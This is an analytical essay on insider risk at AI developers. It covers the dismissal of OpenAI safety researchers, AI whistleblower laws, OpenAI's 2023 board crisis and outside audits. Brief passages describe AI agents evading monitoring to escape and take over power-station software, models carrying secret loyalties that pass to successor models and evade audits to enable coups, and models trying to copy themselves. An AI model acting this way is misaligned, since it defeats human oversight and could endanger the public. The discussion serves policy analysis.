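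Wang's case concerned an executive's email. She had received access to the executive's inbox to help with recruiting, and says she asked the IT department to remove that access nearly a year before her dismissal. In her account, which Financial Express quotes, her phone's mail app mixed the executive's inbox with her own. She says she opened a sensitive message by mistake in September and told the executive within minutes.

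All three deny having shared confidential information with anyone outside the company. Greenblatt denies being The Information's source.

| Matter | What both sides accept | What they dispute or leave unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| Talks with Greenblatt | Korbak and Balesni used Signal, which OpenAI had not approved | Whether they told him anything confidential |
| The executive's inbox | Wang had access, and OpenAI says it had no problem with the access itself | What she did that justified dismissal |
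| Other misconduct | OpenAI has not described it publicly | Whether there was any |
| Safety policy | OpenAI should work with outside assessors and keep models' reasoning readable | Whether arguing for this contributed to the dismissals |

### OpenAI's case

OpenAI answered the researchers on 9 October in a statement that The Indian Express (2026) reproduces. OpenAI said an investigation had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter they published", and that the decisions "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out". It also told NPR that all three had broken its policies more than once and that the misconduct went beyond their work with an outside evaluator (KJZZ, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026).

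Even on the facts that the researchers accept, OpenAI has a serious argument that it can't leave each researcher to decide which parts of a secret architecture are harmless to share. An architecture is know-how, which can leak through a conversation. A competitor may infer from a proposal to avoid a certain design that somebody is considering it, even if the proposal contains no names or numbers. Anthropic, which has a better public record of working with METR's staff, also excludes model architectures from what its employees should share with them, because it considers the risk of leaks high.

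Disappearing messages make an investigator's job harder because they remove the evidence of what somebody said. Korbak calls them a "basic security best practice" in Silicon Valley, and they protect a conversation if someone steals the phone, but they protect a leaker just as well. OpenAI also had reason to be nervous, since its staff had found the recorder in the executives' conference room on 30 September.

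The company also has legitimate reasons to stay silent, since describing the breach in detail could reveal the secret or further damage the three researchers' reputations. According to the researchers themselves, 394 OpenAI employees signed the petition on pacing, so signing it can't by itself explain why the company dismissed these three.

### The researchers' case

In their open letter of 8 October, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni argue that they followed the working norms of the time. The Hugging Face investigation was unprecedented, and the company was still writing the rules for it while Korbak worked on it. Balesni says he kept his managers informed and discussed his proposal with board members and senior executives. They write that if conduct that was normal in September was a reason for dismissal in October, everyone at OpenAI has to guess what is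 allowed.

The researchers also say that OpenAI has never told them in writing what they did wrong. Korbak says he learned only that the problem was how he communicated with METR, with no dates or examples he could respond to. Balesni publicly invited the company to write to him with its specific concerns and predicted that it wouldn't, "because our firing was pretextual".

Some of the conduct looks more like carelessness than betrayal. If Wang reported her own mistake as quickly as she says, that counts in her favour, because someone spying on an executive has little reason to mention it. But a spy who expected someone to find the visit in the access logs might also report it first.

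The researchers had also been in conflict with management over matters related to the alleged offence. Korbak had complained internally that METR wouldn't get enough access, while Mia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outsiders from seeing the company's intellectual property. This conflict supports either explanation, because an employee who pushes hard for outside access is more likely both to annoy managers and to share too much.

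Both explanations could be true. The researchers may have broken a rule that OpenAI would have enforced less strictly against people who had not criticised it. The most useful evidence would be how the company treated other employees who used Signal for work or opened messages they shouldn't have. The dismissals would look like retaliation if those employees usually received a warning, but the researchers' case would be much weaker if they were dismissed too. OpenAI could show the relevant disciplinary records to an independent reviewer without publishing them.

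OpenAI said it agreed with the letter's recommendations, but the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz points out that it would have said so whether or not it meant it. Its actions are better evidence of its intentions. The researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to end its work with METR, but on 16 November it signed agreements with METR and three other assessors. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of what chief executive Sam Altman had promised in September.

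*OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) describes a letter of 29 October from 20 House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas. They asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why that justified dismissal, and requested answers by 13 November. They also cited a New York Times report that two employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face attack, that OpenAI wasn't monitoring its newest models properly in testing. Executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move fast. If that is right, some employees recognised the danger in advance, and OpenAI has a strong interest in hearing such warnings in future. Korbak says former colleagues now tell him they are afraid to raise concerns or talk to outsiders.

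### Earlier disputes over leaking and warning

OpenAI had a similar dispute in 2024. That April, Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reported that the company had dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov after an internal investigation. Aschenbrenner had worked on the "superalignment" team, which studied how to control AI systems more capable than people. The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks* noted that nobody outside the company knew what they had allegedly leaked.

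Aschenbrenner gave his version in a podcast interview that June. He said he had written a memo warning that OpenAI's security was too weak to stop foreign spies, and had shared it with board members after a security incident. He said the company later dismissed him for sending three outside researchers a document on safety and security planning. He had removed what he thought was sensitive, but OpenAI considered one remaining passage confidential. The company denied that his security concerns had led to his departure.

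Aschenbrenner's story resembles Balesni's, because each man says he removed sensitive material from a document before sharing it, and the company disagreed about what was confidential. But Aschenbrenner knew which act OpenAI objected to, so he could defend it in public. Mowshowitz thinks this made OpenAI look worse and that the experience might explain why the company has revealed less this time, though this is a guess. If it is correct, companies have a bad incentive to keep their accusations vague, because specific ones are easier to challenge.

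The same month, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". One of them was Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch recount in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (2026) that he had risked nearly $2 million in OpenAI equity by refusing to sign a promise never to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

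The signatories argued that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns. They said ordinary whistleblower laws did not help because those laws protect reports of illegal conduct, and many AI risks did not yet involve breaking any law. They asked companies to let employees report risks anonymously to the board, to regulators and to a suitable independent organisation, and not to retaliate against employees who go public after other ways of raising a concern have failed. They accepted that companies could protect trade secrets in the process, although this is hardest when the risk comes from the secret itself.

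### When a warning and a leak are the same act

A rule against sharing secrets applies to anyone who sends a confidential document outside the company, whatever their motive. The access log can look the same whether the sender is a spy, an employee who likes talking to journalists, or a researcher who thinks the public is in danger.

All three are malicious insiders by Martin and Mercer's definition, since each uses access for an unauthorised purpose. An employer that wants to treat them differently has to judge their motives, which would be hard even for an impartial employer, and employers often aren't impartial. If the document embarrasses the company, the people it criticises may be the ones judging the sender's motives, and they may sincerely come to see a critic as disloyal.

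Similar disputes arise elsewhere in the technology industry. EIN Presswire's *Grassley Probes Meta on Disclosures Alleging Company Disregarded Child Safety Risks* (2026) reproduces a July letter to Meta in which Senator Chuck Grassley raised allegations that the company had maligned whistleblowers as "leakers" and dismissed two of them after they cooperated with a Senate committee. If the allegations are true, Meta applied the language of insider threats to people who had made lawful disclosures to Congress.

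Whistleblower law partly avoids the problem of proving motive. A court can examine whom the employee told, what the information concerned, and whether the employee had good grounds for believing it, all of which are much easier to establish. The choice of recipient is also some evidence of motive, since a spy would want the secret to reach a rival or a foreign state rather than a regulator.

### Whom the laws protect

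California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI that took effect in January 2026, protects some disclosures about dangers even when no law has been broken. The EU AI Act relies on the EU's general whistleblower directive of 2019, which has covered breaches of the Act since August 2026. The proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act would create federal protection in the United States.

| | SB 53 | EU AI Act | Proposed federal act |
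|---|---|---|---|
| Who is protected | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | Employees, contractors, job applicants, former staff and others who learn of a breach through work | Current and former employees and independent contractors |
| What they can report | A specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53's rules for frontier developers | Breaches of the Act | Security weaknesses that expose AI technology to theft, breaches of federal law, and failures to respond to specific dangers |
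| Whom they can tell | The state attorney general, federal authorities, a superior, or a covered colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem | An internal channel or a public authority, and the public in limited circumstances | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, or people in the company with authority to act |

SB 53's protection is narrow. A catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Engineers whose jobs don't involve safety incidents fall outside its special protection, even if they see the same evidence as a covered colleague. California's older whistleblower law protects employees more generally, but only for reporting suspected violations of the law.

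SB 53 helps employees prove why an employer acted. An employee has to show that a protected disclosure probably contributed to the dismissal. The company then has to produce clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway, for legitimate reasons. A company would therefore have a strong incentive to explain the dismissal in court, even if it had refused to do so publicly. The law also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel for raising concerns, give monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and report to directors every quarter.

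The European directive covers more people. According to its preamble, a person's motives for reporting are irrelevant if they had reasonable grounds to believe the information was true. People can go public if, for example, they have told the authorities and nobody has taken appropriate action in time, or if the public faces an imminent danger. But the directive protects reports of breaches, so it may not cover a danger that the AI Act doesn't address. A researcher dismissed in San Francisco would also find it hard to rely on European employment protection.

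Grassley introduced the federal bill in May 2025 with bipartisan support. According to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), he tried to speed it through the Senate in late September 2026 by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. The bill was still pending in early November. It would have fit a complaint like Aschenbrenner's, because it covers security weaknesses that could let a foreign power steal AI technology.

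A separate draft from June 2026 would add whistleblower protections but also override state laws on model development for three years, according to Semafor's *Washington weighs new bipartisan AI proposal*. Depending on the final wording, employees could gain federal protection but lose some of their protection under California law.

### A disclosure to an outside evaluator

Suppose a researcher at a Californian frontier developer tests whether the company's monitoring catches AI agents that try to escape. She finds that it misses most attempts, and that the same agents can take over software that runs power stations. Her manager refuses to delay the next training run. Without asking permission, she sends a summary to an outside evaluator who works with the company.

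She is probably a covered employee, because her job is to assess the risk of serious incidents. Her test results give her reasonable cause to believe there is a specific and substantial danger, and an attack on power stations could plausibly reach the law's threshold. Her case would be weaker if she had only a general fear that AI was advancing too fast or that a future design might be hard to monitor.

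SB 53 would still not protect the message, because an outside evaluator is not the attorney general, a federal authority, her superior or a colleague. An agreement that gave the evaluator a desk and a company login would probably not change this, because its staff would still not be the developer's employees. The law would have protected her if she had sent the same summary to the attorney general. That office has shown that it can act on such information. In November 2026, it sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, alleging inadequate monitoring of the company's tests, as CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports.

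Her earlier complaint to her manager would be protected as well. If the company dismissed her, she could argue that this complaint had contributed to the decision, even though her message to the evaluator was unprotected. The company would answer that it would have dismissed anyone who sent such a message. The court would then look at how the company had treated other employees who shared information without permission.

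If the company had authorised the contact, as Korbak and Balesni say OpenAI did, the researcher wouldn't need a whistleblower law to justify the conversation itself. The dispute would be about what exactly the company had permitted. SB 53 doesn't determine that, so a written company rule would help her more than the statute would.

### Cover for real leakers

Companies have reason to fear that broad whistleblower protection would help the people they most need to catch. An employee who expects an investigation could file a safety complaint and then call any discipline retaliation. Security staff might hesitate to examine a known critic's phone. If employees could lawfully send secrets to any AI safety organisation, foreign spies would try to infiltrate those organisations, which have far smaller security budgets than the developers.

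Limiting protection to designated recipients addresses much of this concern. The law protects only the particular disclosure, so someone who reports a danger to the attorney general and also uploads the company's designs to a private account is still liable for the upload. The attorney general doesn't need the model weights to investigate a monitoring failure, so copying them would be hard to defend as part of the report.

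Federal trade-secret law already works roughly this way. Since 2016, the statute under which the jury convicted Ding has exempted people who disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. Ding could not have used this exemption for files he took to build a company. The word "solely" means that motive still matters, but a confidential message to an official is much easier to defend than an upload to a personal cloud account.

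An attorney general's office may lack the expertise to judge whether a new architecture will make models impossible to monitor, whereas an evaluator such as METR might see the problem immediately. Legislators could add a short list of approved evaluators to the recipients of protected disclosures, limit what employees may send them, and require both sides to use a recorded channel. Some secrets would still be at greater risk than if no outsider could see them. Architectures might need a separate arrangement, such as letting the evaluator read a document on the company's premises without taking a copy.

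Korbak and his co-authors ask OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. Clear rules would also help the company's investigators. When the limits are vague, a careful researcher can break them by accident, so a breach is weak evidence of bad intent. If employees have a working, approved channel and know what they may send through it, secretly using another one is much harder to explain as a mistake.

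## The OpenAI board dispute and the argument against relying on trust

OpenAI's managers dismissed the three safety researchers without publishing a detailed reason. In November 2023, the company's directors had dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, with almost as little explanation. They agreed to take him back four days later.

OpenAI's directors had all the formal power they needed. OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit organisation, and when it restructured in 2019 to raise money, the non-profit's board kept control of everything, including the business. In its announcement of the dismissal, OpenAI (2023) stressed that most directors were independent and that the independent directors held no shares in the company. In theory, they could therefore restrain people who stood to gain a great deal from its growth.

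### The dismissal and the return

On 17 November 2023, the board announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it and that this had made it harder for the directors to do their job. It gave no examples. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. The remaining directors were chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and three independent members, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner.

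According to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*, 95% of OpenAI's staff signed a letter demanding that the board resign and reinstate Altman. Altman recalled, in messages he and Taylor sent to employees afterwards, that Microsoft, a major investor, was ready to take in the whole staff if he could not return. The directors would have kept the company's name and model weights, but they could have lost much of its know-how with the staff who were ready to leave.

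On 21 November, the board agreed to rehire Altman. Sutskever, McCauley and Toner lost their seats. D'Angelo stayed, joined by Bret Taylor, who became chairman, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary. Microsoft got a non-voting observer on the board.

Later reporting filled in some of the missing reasons. Transformer recounts an allegation that Altman had given one director the false impression that McCauley wanted Toner off the board. Sutskever had reportedly listed 20 occasions when he thought Altman had misled executives.

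The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate, and its lawyers read more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people. In the summary that OpenAI published, WilmerHale attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust between Altman and the directors. It found that the directors had acted within their broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

### A failed check or a badly used one

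One reading is that a check on power failed. The directors concluded that the chief executive was misleading them and removed him, using a power that existed for such situations. He then returned as chief executive, and three of the four directors lost their seats. WilmerHale's findings partly support this reading, since the firm accepted that the board's public statement accurately gave its reasons for removing him.

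The other reading is that the directors used the check badly and other people corrected them. WilmerHale found that they had acted hastily, without warning important partners, holding a full inquiry or letting Altman respond. It also found that worries about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances had not prompted the decision. Employees had good grounds to object, because their company was collapsing and nobody would explain why. Murati's account supports this reading because she was critical of Altman's management. She later testified that he had set executives against one another and had at times been deceptive, but Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) reports that she had wanted him to stay and had pressed the directors for a fuller justification.

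The review doesn't settle the matter. If Altman's conduct did not require removal, the board was still free to dismiss him. Taylor and Summers, who oversaw the review, had joined the board as part of the deal that brought Altman back. According to Transformer, the Washington Post reported that employees had no way to give the investigators information confidentially. After the review, Toner and McCauley said in a statement that deception and resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable.

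More evidence emerged in May 2026, when Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI came to trial. Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now owns a competitor, accused it of betraying its non-profit purpose. Mint's *Musk, Altman Management Styles Come Under Fire at OpenAI Trial* quotes Toner's testimony about Altman's "pattern of behavior related to his honesty, candor and resistance to board oversight". She and McCauley said Altman had told them that a new model had cleared a safety review when it hadn't. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury*, reports Murati's testimony that Altman once told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a model to skip the internal safety board. She said she did not think he was telling the truth.

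These witnesses had reasons to be critical, since Toner and McCauley had lost the dispute and Murati now runs a rival AI company. The court also did not decide whether they were right. CityNews' *Federal court rejects Elon Musk's claims against OpenAI* (2026) reports that the jury found Musk had sued too late, and Gulf News' *Statute of limitations* (2026) says the jury therefore never reached the merits of his claims. Even a verdict on those claims, which concerned the company's charitable purpose, would not have shown whether the board was right to dismiss its chief executive.

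If the testimony is accurate, WilmerHale's finding about safety is less reassuring than it sounds. Directors who are falsely told that a model has passed a review may see no safety problem. They would regard the false statement as a matter of candour, but it would also have deprived them of information they needed to judge safety.

Both readings can be true. A documented case might have persuaded Murati, and perhaps some of the staff. But even well-prepared directors would have faced employees whose shares could lose much of their value and who all had job offers from an investor. The directors had the legal right to dismiss Altman, but they had not collected evidence they could show others or found enough support to survive the reaction.

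### Promises that their makers can change

Companies also try to restrain themselves with published commitments. Outsiders can read these and complain if the company breaks them, but the people a commitment restrains can usually rewrite it.

In 2023, Anthropic promised to pause development if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards. It dropped that pledge in February 2026, and Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developers would lose the ability to do safety research on the most capable models.

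This may be right, and an honest company could change its mind for this reason. But Anthropic already had competitors in 2023. A promise to pause matters most when pausing would be expensive, which is also when the argument about competitors is most tempting. Outsiders can't tell whether the company revised its judgment or gave in to commercial pressure, and its own leaders might not be sure either.

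The facts are less clear in OpenAI's case. Its Preparedness team assessed whether new models could cause catastrophes and designed ways to contain them. In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded the team at the end of July. Dent's *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* (2026) gives the reported reason in its title. OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time. A spokesperson denied the report in TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), saying, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The spokesperson added that the leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement reported to the head of safety, Saachi Jain. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026) carries the same statement.

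According to both accounts, senior people now handle different risks separately. TNW reasonably argues that a central team can end up filing warnings without acting on them, while specialists who sit with the engineers may notice problems sooner. OpenAI also slowed its next model in early August after finding that the model's cyber abilities had reached a critical level, so someone there could still intervene. But there may be no single team that sees all the risks together, and outsiders no longer know whom to hold responsible for the overall judgment.

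OpenAI's earlier promise to give its superalignment team 20% of its computing power is easier to assess. Jan Leike, who led the team with Sutskever, said when he resigned in May 2024 that the team had been "struggling for compute". OpenAI closed the team the same week and said it was integrating the work into its other research.

This shows that outsiders can learn little from a voluntary commitment about what a company will do two years later, even if everyone who signed it was sincere. It does not prove that anyone acted in bad faith.

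### Why leaders are a special kind of insider

A chief executive may be able to order the kind of act that the intern at ByteDance had to hide from his colleagues. Leaders can suspend a control, grant an exception, or change the rule so that a forbidden act becomes authorised. They also appoint and pay many of the people who are supposed to check them.

Leaders can also justify unusual access more easily. An engineer who asks for an unreleased model without safety filters needs a reason connected with a particular task, but the same request from the chief executive looks like ordinary supervision. By Murati's account, if she had not doubted a sentence about what the lawyers had said, a model could have bypassed the safety board.

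Two-person control weakens for the same reason, because an approver who would question a colleague's request may give way to the chief executive.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe an extreme form of this problem in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report for the research organisation Forethought. They argue that advanced AI could let a very small group, or even one person, seize control of a country. Until now, that has required the cooperation of many soldiers and officials, some of whom might refuse. For example, if a plot needs 20 people and each has a 90% chance of going along with it, the chance that all 20 do so is only about 12%. If AI systems replace all but three of them, the chance that the remaining three all go along is about 73%. These numbers are rough because real people influence one another. Each human participant could also warn others about the plot.

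Davidson and his colleagues warn that an executive could have a secret loyalty trained into a model. If AI systems later do most of the work of building new models, the loyal model could pass its loyalty on to its successors, and very few people would need to know. Governments and armed forces might then adopt those successors for their ordinary abilities. Control of part of an army could be enough to seize power, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other units failed to intervene. Testing might not reveal the loyalty, because auditors often miss far simpler hidden behaviours.

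Exclusive access is a separate danger that doesn't require a hidden flaw in the model. Once AI can do the work of a company's best researchers, whoever controls the computers could run enormous numbers of copies. The company's leaders could have them plan strategy, find software flaws or design weapons while the public used a weaker model. Developers already use their models before releasing them. A longer delay, or a larger gap in ability, would give a few people an advantage that outsiders might not know about.

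Much of this is speculative. The scenario assumes that armed forces will hand over a great deal of control to AI, and competition between several developers with similar models would reduce any one company's advantage. Still, the proposed precautions are useful in less dramatic cases, and none of them depends on knowing whether a particular chief executive is ambitious. Davidson and his colleagues want developers to build models that refuse to help anyone, including the developers' own leaders, seize power illegally. They also want audits for secret loyalties and access to the strongest models for several independent parties.

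### The argument in steps

The case against relying on trust in developers runs as follows.

1. Nobody can verify a developer's intent with confidence.
2. Good intent can change, or yield to pressure.
3. Dual-use work gives no outward sign of whether its purpose is good or bad.
4. Some of the harms that developers could cause cannot be undone.
5. Safeguards against those harms must therefore hold whatever the developer intends.

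One can argue against relying on trust without accusing anyone of dishonesty. The argument would apply even to a company whose staff were all honest, because outsiders could not know that they were, and the staff might not stay honest.

The argument also has the unstated premise that suitable safeguards exist and are worth their cost. Suppose a safeguard costs $50 million a year and halves the chance that an insider causes a disaster worth $1 trillion. Its expected benefit exceeds its cost if the annual chance of such a disaster is above one in 10,000, but nobody knows whether the chance is that high. If intentions are as hard to verify as the first premise implies, it is also hard to estimate how many people have bad ones, so the argument supports having safeguards without determining how much to spend on them.

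The argument against relying on trust is much older than AI. In *Of the Independency of Parliament* (1741), the philosopher David Hume endorsed the maxim that in designing a constitution "every man ought to be supposed a knave". He thought this was "false in fact" but "true in politics", because people behave worse in groups. Concern for their reputation restrains them in private life, he argued, but members of a party can count on its approval for whatever serves the party. Employees who believe that their company must win for the good of humanity may be in a similar position.

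*Federalist No. 51* (1788), which historians usually attribute to James Madison, argues that a government has to be able to control itself as well as the people. "If men were angels, no government would be necessary," Madison wrote. He wanted to divide power among offices and give each office-holder both the means and a personal motive to resist the others. OpenAI's 2023 board had the formal legal power to resist. Its independent directors had no financial stake to defend, which protected their judgment, but nearly everyone else with influence over the company had a strong motive to overrule them.

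The comparison has limits. Citizens cannot easily leave a state, whereas OpenAI's staff could move to Microsoft within a week. Governments also have courts and police to enforce their constitutions, while a company that breaks its own policy may face only bad publicity.

### Someone must be trusted in the end

Every safeguard depends on people. Approvers can approve dishonestly, auditors can lie, and whoever checks the auditors may be corrupt too. A critic may say that if trust is unavoidable, a company might as well choose good leaders and let them work.

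A company still has to trust people, but it can depend less on each one. Suppose that each director has a 5% chance of being willing to abuse power. If one director decides alone, the risk is one in 20. If a decision needs three of five directors, and each one's willingness is independent of the others', the chance that at least three are willing is about one in 860.

The directors' independence is doubtful, since a chief executive who chooses them may choose friends. Dividing power makes it harder for a few people to do harm, but also harder for a few people to stop it, so any emergency power to halt a system should need fewer approvals than the power to release one.

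### Captured institutions

Institutions can come to serve the people they are supposed to restrain. The OpenAI dispute ended with new directors on the board, who then commissioned the review of the events that led to their appointment. A government regulator might depend on the companies for expertise, or the government might want the power that advanced AI offers. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar include heads of state among those who could use AI to attempt a coup. A captured institution can be worse than none, because its approval reassures people who would otherwise be suspicious.

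Madison proposed setting rivals against one another, writing that "ambition must be made to counteract ambition." The Musk trial is an imperfect example. Musk had a commercial interest in damaging OpenAI, and the company called his lawsuit an attempt to sabotage a competitor. Whatever his motives, the lawsuit produced useful evidence. Former directors and executives testified under oath, and details emerged about safety reviews that were missing from OpenAI's published summary.

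Rivalry alone is not enough, because competitors have no reason to expose practices they share, and litigation came years after the events. Outside auditors could act sooner if the developer cannot choose what they see or replace them for objecting. Having several independent institutions makes capture harder, but someone with enough money or political power might still capture them all.

### Controls that make people behave worse

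People who feel distrusted may stop making an effort. Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld tested this in *The Hidden Costs of Control* (2006). In their experiment, one participant played a worker with 120 points and another an employer with none. The worker could give points to the employer, who received two for each point given. Before the worker decided, the employer could impose a minimum or leave the choice free. A purely selfish worker would give nothing if free to choose and exactly the minimum otherwise, so an employer facing such a worker would always gain by imposing one.

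| Minimum available to the employer | Average given when the employer imposed it | Average given when the employer did not |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 12.2 | 25.1 |
| 10 points | 17.5 | 23.0 |
| 20 points | 25.4 | 26.7 |

Imposing the lowest minimum cut the average gift by about half. The highest minimum reduced it only slightly, because the extra amount selfish workers had to give nearly made up for what generous workers withheld. A weak control may therefore be the worst choice, since it insults honest people without stopping dishonest ones.

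In *Hidden Costs of Control* (2012), Anthony Ziegelmeyer, Katrin Schmelz and Matteo Ploner repeated the two weaker versions with 476 participants. Their results largely conflicted with the original ones. The hidden costs were smaller, and usually too small to make control counterproductive.

The experiment also measured average generosity, whereas safeguards against catastrophe are meant to stop the worst behaviour of a very few people. A company might accept slightly less enthusiasm from 3,000 employees to stop one who would steal the weights. Falk and Kosfeld also found that workers gave more when the experimenters fixed a minimum than when the employer chose to impose it. This suggests that people mind a personal sign of distrust more than a rule that applies to everyone. Requiring two people to approve every copy of the weights, including the chief executive's, should therefore cause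 less resentment than extra monitoring of employees whom a manager dislikes.

The objection still has some force because safety also depends on effort that no rule can compel, such as an engineer mentioning something odd in a log. If Korbak is right that former colleagues are now afraid to raise concerns, OpenAI may be losing warnings that no control would replace.

### Slowing the careful more than the careless

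A company that adopts strict safeguards spends money and time that a careless competitor saves. If the competitor gets ahead as a result, the safeguards may leave the world less safe. This was Anthropic's reason for dropping its pledge. It is a serious reason because one company's safeguards don't restrain another company.

The usual reply is that governments should apply the same rules to every developer. That would remove much of the disadvantage within one country, though developers elsewhere might still ignore the rules. Until then, the objection is stronger against some safeguards than others. A long pause gives competitors time to catch up, but protecting the weights helps a careful company keep its lead, since a thief could give years of its work to a less careful one. Requiring two people to approve rare, sensitive actions slows a company too little to decide a race.

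Another problem with the objection is that every developer can describe itself as the careful one that must not fall behind. Outsiders would have to judge which company means it, and the argument began with how hard that is. A regulator who accepted the objection from every developer would end up with no safeguards.

### The weakest premises

The second premise seems the most secure. It claims only that intentions can change, and the history of company commitments shows how easily even published intentions do. The first premise also holds up well if "with confidence" means confidently enough to let someone act unsupervised.

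The third premise is too broad. It fits the MegaSyn experiment well, because changing a scoring rule looked like routine research, but it doesn't fit Ding's arrangement with the entry badge or a recorder behind a television. Much misconduct leaves outward signs, even when its ultimate purpose stays unclear. The premise is easiest to defend if it covers only work that an employee has permission to do.

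The fourth depends on forecasts. Nobody can recall copied weights once they have spread, but the damage would depend on what the model can help people do and how well others can defend themselves. Other harms are easy to reverse, as when xAI restored Grok's instructions. The argument is therefore much stronger for a model that could help someone make a biological weapon than for one that writes advertisements.

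The unstated premise is at least as weak, because no known safeguard holds against every possible intention. A chief executive, a board and an auditor who conspired could probably defeat any safeguard described so far. A more defensible conclusion is that preventing an irreversible harm should never depend on one person's good intent. This doesn't require perfect safeguards, but it does mean that a chief executive should not be able to suspend the most important ones alone.

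## Outside checks: audits, embedded evaluators and the White House accord

A chief executive who can't suspend a safeguard alone may still find a few colleagues to help. Outsiders make such collusion riskier if they can see inside the company and report what they find without asking permission. Before 2026, developers mostly invited outside evaluators to test particular models and decided how much to show them. Six large American companies have since promised outside audits, two developers have let evaluators into their offices, and California, New York and Illinois now have laws on frontier AI.

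### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. Each company promised to monitor its models during training and use, and to have an internal team check the monitoring works. An independent external auditor or evaluator would assess both. An independent committee of the board would receive the reports and make sure the company fixed any problems.

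Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is not legally binding. National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* explains that it sets no penalties and puts no federal agency in charge of compliance. The accord also doesn't prescribe a testing method. The companies will meet regularly to develop the standards themselves, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes that the accord says only that turning these promises into law may make sense "over time".

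The accord also doesn't say what makes an auditor independent. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that a company could hire the firm that helped design its controls, or agree on a scope so narrow that it leaves out the main risks. She compares two companies that could both say they had kept their promise, although one audit was far stricter than the other. The gap she describes is real, though her firm sells AI audits and would gain from formal qualifications.

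*The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, from the libertarian Cato Institute, presents the freedom to choose an auditor as an advantage because it avoids the problems of government licensing. It adds that the Federal Trade Commission might punish companies that break their public promises. That threat is weak while the promises are vague, because a company can hardly break a promise to hire an independent auditor if nobody has defined independence.

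The accord lists cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that hack into systems as risks, but it does not list insiders. An auditor could still examine protection against theft by staff as part of cybersecurity, if the company agreed. The board committee may matter more for insiders at the top, because it would make it harder for a chief executive to keep an unwelcome report from the directors. But in 2023 OpenAI's directors already thought they had been misled, and they still did not prevail.

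### What the laws require

| Check | Who is checked | Who checks, and what they receive | Penalty | Insiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Six signatories | An auditor the company chooses, with no guaranteed access | None in the accord | Not among the listed risks |
| California's SB 53 | Mainly developers of the largest models with revenue above $500 million | State officials, who receive incident reports and summaries of risks from internal use | Up to $1 million per violation | Companies must describe how they protect unreleased weights from "internal or external parties" |
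| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much the same developers | State officials, who receive similar reports | Up to $1 million, or $3 million for a repeated violation | Substantially the same wording as California's |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Developers that sign it | The European AI Office, which can demand documents and access to models | Fines under the AI Act of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Signatories must take specific measures against insider threats |

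The two state laws depend heavily on companies' own statements. They require a developer to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it, but Delaney and colleagues observe that neither law sets a minimum standard for the plan. A company that openly excluded sophisticated insiders from its security standard, as Anthropic did, could apparently comply, though it would face more legal risk if it promised to stop them and didn't try.

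SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. This rule would miss many insider cases, because a theft of model weights counts as a critical incident only if it results in death or injury. If an employee copied a frontier model for a foreign government, the developer would not have to report it until someone was killed or injured.

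The EU code deals with insiders most directly. Its signatories agree to protect their models against theft and sabotage by insiders, including AI models that try to copy themselves. The listed measures include background checks on people who could reach unreleased weights and checks of training data for signs of tampering. These have the same weaknesses as screening programmes and backdoor tests, but a regulator can at least ask whether a company has carried them out. A developer that doesn't sign must still comply with the AI Act but can choose another way to show that it does.

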